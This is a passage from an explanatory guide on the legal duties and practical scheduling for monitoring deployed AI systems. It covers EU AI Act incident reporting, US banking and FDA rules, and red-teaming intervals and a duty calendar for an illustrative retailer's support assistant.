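Suppose an employer notices on March 1 that the ranking tool has been rejecting nearly everyone over 50. The employer must tell the provider immediately, and the provider must report by March 16, though it can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. The deadline is counted from when someone becomes aware of the incident, not from when it happens, so it doesn't speed up detection. A provider that rarely looks at its data could meet every deadline in Article 73 while neglecting its duties under Article 72.

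After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A team that rolls back a faulty version to protect people should therefore first save that version, its settings and its logs.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026. Accounts conflict on how it changed the monitoring dates. According to Latvijas Banka, incident reporting starts on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and on August 2, 2028 for Annex I products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of regulations, instead lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying to many Annex I products since August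 2, 2026.

The two dates differ because the official text of the amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections cover the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of companies, including those in Article 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they still apply from August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date.

But another provision limits the effect of these two articles for now. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the Chapter III date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Every high-risk system on sale in December 2026 is on the market before that date. Article 72 also obliges providers to check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. The later dates are therefore the better guide in practice, although a court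 could read the text differently. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also puts the start of the high-risk rules in 2027 and 2028.

| High-risk system | Monitoring duties start in practice | If it was already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| Annex I products covered directly by the Act, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
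| Systems intended for public authorities | The date for their type | Must comply by August 2, 2030 at the latest |

Machinery now follows a separate route. According to the preamble to the European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission must write equivalent requirements, including those of Articles 72 and 73, into the EU's machinery law. These requirements should apply by August 2, 2028.

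The exemption for older systems covers a type and model, not just the individual copies already sold. A company that first sells its ranking tool in October 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2028 without taking on the new duties, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must meet all of them from the first day. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives August 2, 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, which doesn't match the amended article.

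Retraining could end the exemption. The Act's original preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Retraining the October tool on newer applications probably wouldn't qualify if the tool still does the same job equally well, but letting it reject applicants without human review might. The provider should record its reasons each time it treats a new version as the same system, because a regulator may ask for them years later.

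The amendment also made the template for monitoring plans voluntary. The earlier wording of the European Union's *Article 72* required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2, 2026. The Commission now has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary one. Providers still have to write a plan, but they can choose its form so that, according to the preamble, they can fit monitoring to their own organisation. Providers that wait for the template may have only three months to use it before the rules apply to the first systems.

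Some providers will report incidents to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. This usually applies when the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several countries still had not appointed their supervisory authorities in summer 2026, and the Commission had not published its final guidance on incident reports, originally due in August 2025.

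### US banks

Banks have monitored statistical models for much longer, because a bad credit model can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. On April 17, 2026, three US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on the subject, a 2011 document widely known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

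In the guidance, ongoing monitoring means evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or market conditions change. If it doesn't, the bank may adjust the model's outputs, recalibrate it or build a new one. The bank should compare outputs with real outcomes and look for persistent deviations beyond thresholds it has set. It should also have people who are independent and influential enough to challenge a model and get it changed.

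How often to monitor a model depends on its type, the availability of new data and how much the bank relies on the results. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new guidance sets no minimum frequency. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had already told community banks in 2025 that they didn't need to validate their models annually.

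The guidance is not binding, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too.

It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank ran the retailer's assistant, the guidance would cover the fraud classifier but not the language model that talks to customers and issues refunds, so the bank would have to decide for itself how to control that model. The OCC announced in April that the regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

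### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a specific version of a medical device, so a manufacturer that retrains its device's software may have to apply again. That can discourage it from fixing a model whose performance has begun to decline.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes in advance. Congress gave the arrangement a basis in law in December 2022, and the FDA's guidance for AI software divides a plan into three parts:

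1. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the way users will receive the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control those risks.

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that finds bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, require a test on 1,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and forbid release if the new version misses more bleeds than the old one. If a retrained version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. Teaching the software to find tumours would fall outside the plan and would normally need a new application.

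In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for future modifications. The product was an early example of this approach, which is partly why the FDA highlighted it in its January 2021 action plan for AI software.

A change control plan is optional. It allows the manufacturer to retrain the model but doesn't require retraining or define when the model has become too old. Separate rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, usually within 30 days. The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the FDA's change control plan. When a high-risk system continues to learn after launch, changes that the provider planned and documented in its first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

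The retailer's retraining policy resembles such a plan in setting tests and conditions for release. But the retailer can change its policy at any time, while a manufacturer has to go back to the FDA before loosening a pass mark.

### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions to federal agencies on "high-impact" AI in Memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a memo from the previous administration. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit.

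For these uses, an agency has to test the system before launch, write an impact assessment, monitor performance and possible harm, train the staff who operate it, and give affected people a way to appeal. The monitoring must include periodic human review. The memo doesn't define "periodic", but the memo it replaced required one at least once a year.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put these practices in place. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies also publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, so outsiders can see which systems an agency considers high-impact. The memo doesn't bind private companies, but those that sell to agencies will probably have to supply some of the evidence.

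### The rules compared

| Rule | Duty | Who bears it | Trigger | Interval | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 72 | Collect and analyse performance data | Provider of a high-risk system | Sale or first use | None fixed | Monitoring plan, data and analysis |
| EU Article 26 | Monitor use, oversee, suspend if there is a risk | Deployer of a high-risk system | Use of the system | None fixed | Logs for at least 6 months |
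| EU Article 73 | Report and investigate | Mainly the provider | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days at most | Incident report, risk assessment |
| SR 26-2 | Check that models perform as expected (not binding) | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Use of a covered model | Depends on the model and its importance | Model inventory, monitoring reports |
| FDA change control plan | Test each planned change as agreed (optional) | Device manufacturer | A planned change | None fixed | Approved plan, test results |
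| OMB M-25-21 | Monitor performance and harm | Federal agency | High-impact use | "Periodic" review; yearly inventory | Impact assessment, inventory |

Regulators have some reason not to set one review interval for all AI models. A fraud model may decay in weeks while a medical model lasts for years, so a single interval would be too long for the first or needlessly short for the second. But without a fixed interval, inspectors can't just check whether a company missed a date. They have to judge whether the interval it chose was reasonable, which is much easier if the company recorded its reasons.

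### The support assistant

The assistant probably falls outside nearly all of these rules. The retailer is not a bank, a device manufacturer or a federal agency, and answering questions about returns is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. The fraud classifier is a closer case because Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but it exempts those used to detect financial fraud, and scoring refund claims isn't a credit decision.

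If the retailer sells in the EU, the AI Act's transparency rules, in force since August 2, 2026, require it to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. A careless prompt or website edit could remove the notice, so the nightly test set should check that it still appears.

Data protection law also applies. If the assistant shows one customer another's address, the retailer may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it. This deadline is shorter than the AI Act's usual 15 days, and it applies whether or not the system is high-risk.

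The retailer could also move into the high-risk category without changing a model. If the finance department started using the fraud scores to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the classifier would be helping to assess creditworthiness, which is on the high-risk list. Evaluating workers is also on the list, and the model judge would be doing that if the head of customer service had it grade the human agents' conversations and used the grades in their performance reviews. The team should therefore ask the legal department about every new use of an existing model, as well as about new models.

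### Why contracts may demand the same records

A company that isn't subject to these rules may have customers that are. Suppose a large US bank wants to license the retailer's classifier to screen disputed card payments. The Federal Reserve's guidance advises banks to monitor vendors' models and compare the results with real outcomes, even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret. The bank can see which payments the classifier flags, but not when the retailer retrained it or how the new version performed in tests. It will probably ask for a contract that requires the retailer to share this information.

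| Possible contract term (illustrative) | Record the retailer already keeps |
|---|---|
| Monthly error rates, split by customer group | Settled disputes, random checks, staff overrides |
| Ten days' notice of a new version | Change log, results of the release tests |
| Notice of serious faults within 48 hours | Incident record |
| Yearly evidence of security testing | Red-team report and retests |

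The contract can be stricter than the rule that prompted it. The guidance lets the bank choose how often to monitor, but the bank has to write a specific frequency into the contract, and the retailer must then meet it. A contract can also make voluntary material, such as NIST's six monitoring categories, compulsory.

EU law requires some of these contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

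The retailer should check what its own vendor will commit to before it signs anything similar for the assistant. It can't promise ten days' notice of a change to the language model if the vendor can make one without notice. It could instead promise to report any change it detects, or negotiate for notice from the vendor first.

A business customer may want its contract to require that records be kept for several years, but data protection law lets the retailer keep personal data only as long as it needs them. The retailer can delete full conversations on schedule and keep the version tags, grades and weekly totals for longer. The remaining records are enough to show how well a version performed, but they can't be used to re-examine a particular answer.

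## Putting the duties on a calendar

Very few laws specify how often a company must check an AI feature, so the team that runs it has to decide. A sensible interval depends on how fast the feature changes, how much harm builds up before anyone notices a fault, how soon evidence arrives, and what each check costs.

### Choosing an interval

A simple formula combines the rate of change, the harm and the cost. Let f be the number of new faults a week, h the harm each fault does per week, c the cost of a check and T the number of weeks between checks. If every check finds all existing faults, a fault that starts at a random time stays open for T/2 weeks on average. The checks and the faults together then cost

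average weekly cost = c/T + fhT/2

This has the same form as the break-even formula for retraining, and it is lowest when

T = √(2c/(fh))

Suppose the support assistant develops four weaknesses a year that only a human red-team exercise would find. If each weakness costs the retailer €2,000 a week and an exercise costs €12,000, the best interval between exercises is about 12.5 weeks. If each weakness costs only €500 a week, the best interval is 25 weeks. An automated test that costs €50 and catches faults as frequent and costly as the €2,000 ones would be worth running every six days. All figures for the assistant are illustrative.

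The formula leaves out the delay before evidence arrives. Payment disputes can take 13 weeks to arrive, so if the fraud manager reviews them monthly, a fault in the classifier goes undetected for about 15.2 weeks on average. Weekly reviews reduce this only to 13.5 weeks, for four times the work. Weekly reviews make more sense for staff overrides, which arrive within days.

Some harms, such as privacy leaks, are too serious to average against the cost of checking, so the retailer checks for them continuously.

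### What official and industry guidance recommends

NIST has not recommended a monitoring interval. Participants in its 2025 workshops asked, "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also asked whether to check on set dates, after certain events, or both. Rao and colleagues list these as open questions.

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests red-teaming high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk agents every six months, with extra tests after significant changes such as a model upgrade or a new tool. Microsoft calls this a reasonable starting point and advises teams to adjust the interval based on the agent's risk and how often it changes.

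The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them, also uses a three-month interval. Its AIUC-1 standard, which accompanies its *Response to Consultation* of July 2026, requires outside experts to test at least that often for harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised tool use.

Neither Microsoft nor AIUC cites evidence that three months works better than two or six. Both have a commercial interest in frequent testing. Microsoft uses its page to promote its product for scheduling tests, and AIUC discloses that it would benefit if more companies bought outside assurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance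 gives them a reason to test properly, because they would lose money on certified agents that fail.

Other guidance sets looser schedules. A Reserve Bank of India committee wants red-teaming to be as frequent as the risk warrants, with extra exercises when threats change, according to Mondaq's *RBI's Move Toward Ethical and Responsible AI in Financial Sector*. For clinical AI, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives weekly or monthly reviews as examples and adds reviews after incidents, sudden changes in performance and system updates.

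AI developers can be vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework that its developer promises to update at least once a year, but finds too little detail on how often the developer checks that its safeguards still work.

### Are quarterly exercises a good idea?

The main argument for testing on a fixed date is that dangers such as a new kind of attack or an unannounced change by the vendor can appear even when the retailer has changed nothing. A fixed date is also harder to put off than an intention to test again soon.

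But when exercises are 13 weeks apart, a fault that arises at a random time between them goes undetected for 6.5 weeks on average. The assistant handles 130,000 conversations in that time, though most won't involve the fault. If the retailer launches a risky new tool the day after an exercise, a fault in it could go undetected for nearly 13 weeks.

Automated tests on every change can shorten the wait. Suppose three quarters of faults begin with a change the retailer makes, and automated tests catch 60% of those before release. The tests then stop 45% of all faults, and the other 55% wait for the next human exercise. The table assumes 100 changes a year, a cost of €50 per test, and human exercises that find every remaining fault.

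| Schedule | Yearly cost | Average time a fault stays open | Conversations in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human exercise every 26 weeks | €24,000 | 13 weeks | 260,000 |
| Human exercise every 13 weeks | €48,000 | 6.5 weeks | 130,000 |
| Tests on every change, human exercise every 26 weeks | €29,000 | 7.2 weeks | 143,000 |
| Tests on every change, human exercise every 13 weeks | €53,000 | 3.6 weeks | 71,500 |

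With automated tests, half-yearly exercises do almost as well as quarterly exercises alone, for about 60% of the cost.

The quality of an exercise can matter more than its frequency. If exercises are T weeks apart and each has an independent chance q of finding a given weakness, the weakness stays open for T × (1/q − 1/2) weeks on average. That is 19.5 weeks for quick quarterly exercises that each find half of the weaknesses, and 15.9 weeks for thorough half-yearly ones that each find 90%. A team that can only hold quarterly exercises by making them superficial should therefore hold fewer and better ones.

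The retailer should run automated tests on every change to the assistant and a thorough human red-teaming exercise every quarter, at least for the first year, because the assistant can pay out money and see customers' addresses, and its prompts and articles change almost every week. After the first four exercises, the retailer can recalculate the interval using how often serious weaknesses appeared and what they cost. Using outside testers every quarter would be hard to justify, since four assessments would cost between $100,000 and $800,000 a year at the prices Forrester gives.

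### Events that should start a test at once

AIUC lists changes after which a company should reassess an AI system. They include new models, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions and groups of customers, as well as incidents and new threats. It generally prefers to retest only the affected parts, provided the company can show that the change left the rest alone. For the assistant, the list could be:

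| Event | Test |
|---|---|
| Edited prompt, help article or search setting | Automated tests on the affected topics, before release |
| New model version, announced or detected | Full test set and red-team suite, then a day of human testing |
| New tool, access to more data or a higher refund limit | Human exercise on the new ability, before release |
| New language, country or product line | Test questions from those customers, then extra grading |
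| Serious incident or near miss | Replay of the failure with different wording and products |
| New attack on a similar assistant | Attempt to reproduce it within two days |
| Change to logging, grading or alerts | A planted fault, to check that the alarm still works |

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, for example because an employee noticed an improper refund before the money left.

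These triggers depend on the team knowing about the event. The marketing department didn't think of its Christmas help article as a change to an AI system. The retailer should connect the tests to the software that publishes articles and prompts, so that nobody has to remember to request a test.

### The assistant's year

Each duty in the calendar has one owner and a deputy who takes over when the owner is away.

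| When | Duty | Owner | Deputy | Hours | Output | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Watch errors and response time | Engineer on call | Second engineer | 2 a week | Alerts | Roll back a change |
| Continuous | Scan replies for privacy leaks | Security lead | Engineer on call | 1 a week | Alerts | Switch off the assistant |
| Continuous | Check refunds against orders every hour | Payments manager | Fraud manager | 2 a week | List of improper refunds | Disable the refund tool |
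| Daily | Read the nightly test results | Support quality lead | Senior support agent | 2.5 a week | Failures, by version | Start a diagnosis |
| Weekly | Grade 400 conversations and update the charts | Support quality lead | Senior support agent | 34 a week | Share of correct answers | Repair or roll back |
| Weekly | Review all indicators and the change log | Product manager | Head of customer service | 4 a week | Tasks with names and dates | Investigate a trend |
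| Monthly | Recheck the model judge | Support quality lead | Senior support agent | 6 a month | Judge's error rates | Recalibrate or replace the judge |
| Monthly | Add up settled fraud disputes | Fraud manager | Payments manager | 6 a month | Extra losses since the last retrain | Train a trial classifier early |
| Quarterly | Run a red-team exercise | Security lead | Fraud manager | 160 a quarter | Findings and new tests | Narrow the assistant's permissions |
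| Quarterly | Compare a trial classifier with the current one | Fraud manager | Payments manager | 27 a quarter | Expected gain | Retrain or wait |
| Quarterly | Review indicators and alert limits | Head of customer service | Support quality lead | 8 a quarter | Dated list of limits | Change a limit or drop an indicator |
| Yearly | Practise a shutdown and a rollback | Engineer on call | Second engineer | 16 a year | Time each step took | Change the emergency plan |
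| Yearly | Review whether to keep the assistant | Head of customer service | Finance manager | 24 a year | Signed decision | Continue, restrict or retire |
| After an event | Run the tests for that event | Product manager | Security lead | About 360 a year | Test results | Stop a release |

The work takes about 3,700 hours a year, roughly two full-time jobs, and almost half of that time is spent grading conversations. The assistant handles 17,600 conversations a week without staff. If an employee needed five minutes for each, checking the assistant would take about 5% of the time it saves.

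The retailer holds the red-team exercises in January, April, July and October. The October exercise leaves several weeks for repairs before the Christmas rush. The yearly review is in April, after the banks have settled most disputes over Christmas refunds. The engineers practise the shutdown in September to check before December that someone has the right password.

### Reviewers, repairs and missed checks

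The people who build the assistant shouldn't decide whether it is good enough. AIUC recommends three levels of control for important AI systems at banks. The owner of the system shows that it works, a separate group challenges the evidence, and internal auditors check that the whole process works. If a bank lacks independent experts, it can hire outside ones.

A simpler division of duties is enough for the retailer. Whoever writes the prompts may fix a fault but may not grade the result, loosen an alert limit or mark a red-team finding as closed. The support quality lead reports to the head of customer service rather than the product manager, who may be under pressure to release the next version. The reviewers don't make every decision, though. In AIUC's own example, an outside tester tries to make an agent issue unauthorised refunds, but the company decides whether the remaining risk is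 acceptable.

Each exercise also needs time set aside for repairs. Suppose an exercise finds eight weaknesses that take 30 hours each to fix. If the engineers have only 120 hours to spare each quarter, four weaknesses remain, and after a year there are 16. The retailer therefore reserves 240 hours for repairs every quarter, in addition to the hours in the calendar. If the backlog still grows for two quarters in a row, the next exercise only retests old findings, and the hours saved go into repairs.

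A missed check should count as a failed one until somebody does it. Otherwise, a week when nobody graded any conversations looks just like a week without problems. The deputy has one working day to make up a daily check, a week for a weekly or monthly one, and two weeks for a quarterly one. If the check still isn't done by then, the retailer releases no new versions, and staff must approve every refund. Those approvals take so much staff time that the head of customer service will want the check done quickly.

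Skipping a quarterly exercise doubles the gap between exercises to 26 weeks. A fault that starts during that gap stays open for 13 weeks on average.

### How schedules fail

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning. The survey found that 23% didn't monitor their systems at all, and about 40% needed between three days and more than a week to find and fix a fault. A daily check saves little time if the fault then goes unrepaired for a week, during which the assistant would have another 20,000 conversations. The researchers recruited most participants through social media and the rest through a paid survey platform, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the industry.

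Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring in medicine as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive". They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Having a plan doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. One participant in the survey struggled with noisy alerts and with making dashboards useful "without being overwhelming". In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found that software usually sends alerts automatically, while dashboards mostly depend on someone choosing to look at them. The assistant's weekly review should therefore end with a written list of tasks. The head of customer service should consider dropping any chart that hasn't led to a task or decision for a year, unless it tracks a rare but serious risk, like a privacy leak.

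Too many alerts cause a similar problem. In the interviews for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), engineers said false alarms wore people out until they silenced the alerts, which could hide real declines. At the retailer, anyone who silences an alert has to give a reason and an end date, when the alert turns back on automatically.

Alert limits become outdated when nobody updates them after a change, such as the assistant's switch to a better model. Each limit should include the date someone last justified it and the version of the assistant it was set for. The outdated limits are then easy to find when a new version is released.

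Tests also become less useful over time. Microsoft warns against rerunning the same attacks indefinitely and recommends adding new ones to each round. For models that judge clinical systems, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly recommends that clinicians review new cases as well as fixed ones. The retailer also brings at least one new tester into each exercise.

Unclear ownership may be the most common cause of failure. In the 2026 review, 30 of the 94 sources mentioned organisational problems such as unclear responsibilities and missing skills, but only ten offered any way to address them. Only the difficulty of finding a fault's cause came up more often, in 31 sources. Naming an owner and a deputy takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even though these figures count publications, including software vendors' websites, and don't show how many teams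 have the problem.

### A version for a small team

Two thirds of the survey's participants worked in teams of ten people or fewer, and one complained about the lack of ready-made monitoring tools for small systems. A shop with two employees and 500 conversations a week can't copy the retailer's calendar. It could do the following:

- **Continuously:** an automatic alert for the one or two worst harms, such as a privacy leak
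- **On every change:** 50 test questions and all attacks that have worked before
- **Weekly:** 30 random conversations, which the person who didn't write the prompt reads, and half an hour for costs and complaints
- **Every six months:** a day of red-teaming by two people, one of them from outside the team
- **Yearly:** a decision on whether to keep the feature

This schedule takes about 200 hours a year, excluding repairs, but is much less sensitive than the retailer's. With 30 conversations and a baseline of 92%, the standard error is five percentage points, so the weekly score will reveal only a severe decline. The person reading the conversations is more likely to notice a particular mistake, such as an outdated return period, than a fall in the average.

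A small team can't watch its assistant as closely as a large one can, so it should give the assistant less power. If an employee approves every refund, the team doesn't need an hourly refund check. The two employees can cover for each other, but they should agree on what happens when both are on holiday. The simplest option is to switch the assistant off and show a contact form.

### When to retire a feature

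One question Rao and colleagues found in the literature is when to stop re-evaluating a model. The team should keep checking the assistant until customers can no longer use it, because a feature that the team has neglected but not switched off is an easy target for fraudsters.

The retailer should write its conditions for retirement in advance, as it does with retraining triggers. It retires the assistant if any of these is true:

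- The assistant has exceeded a harm limit for two quarters in a row despite repairs.
- Nobody has owned it for 30 days.
- The retailer can no longer pay for the essential checks.
- The vendor is withdrawing the model, and no replacement has passed the tests.
- Running and checking the assistant, together with the harm it does, costs more than it saves.

The head of customer service can postpone retirement once, for at most three months, with written reasons and narrower permissions for the assistant.

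On the last day, the engineers revoke the assistant's access to the refund tool and customer records, then remove it from the website and direct customers to staff. The fraud manager keeps tracking payment disputes for another 90 days because some of the assistant's last refunds may turn out to be fraudulent. The retailer also honours any promises the assistant made to customers.
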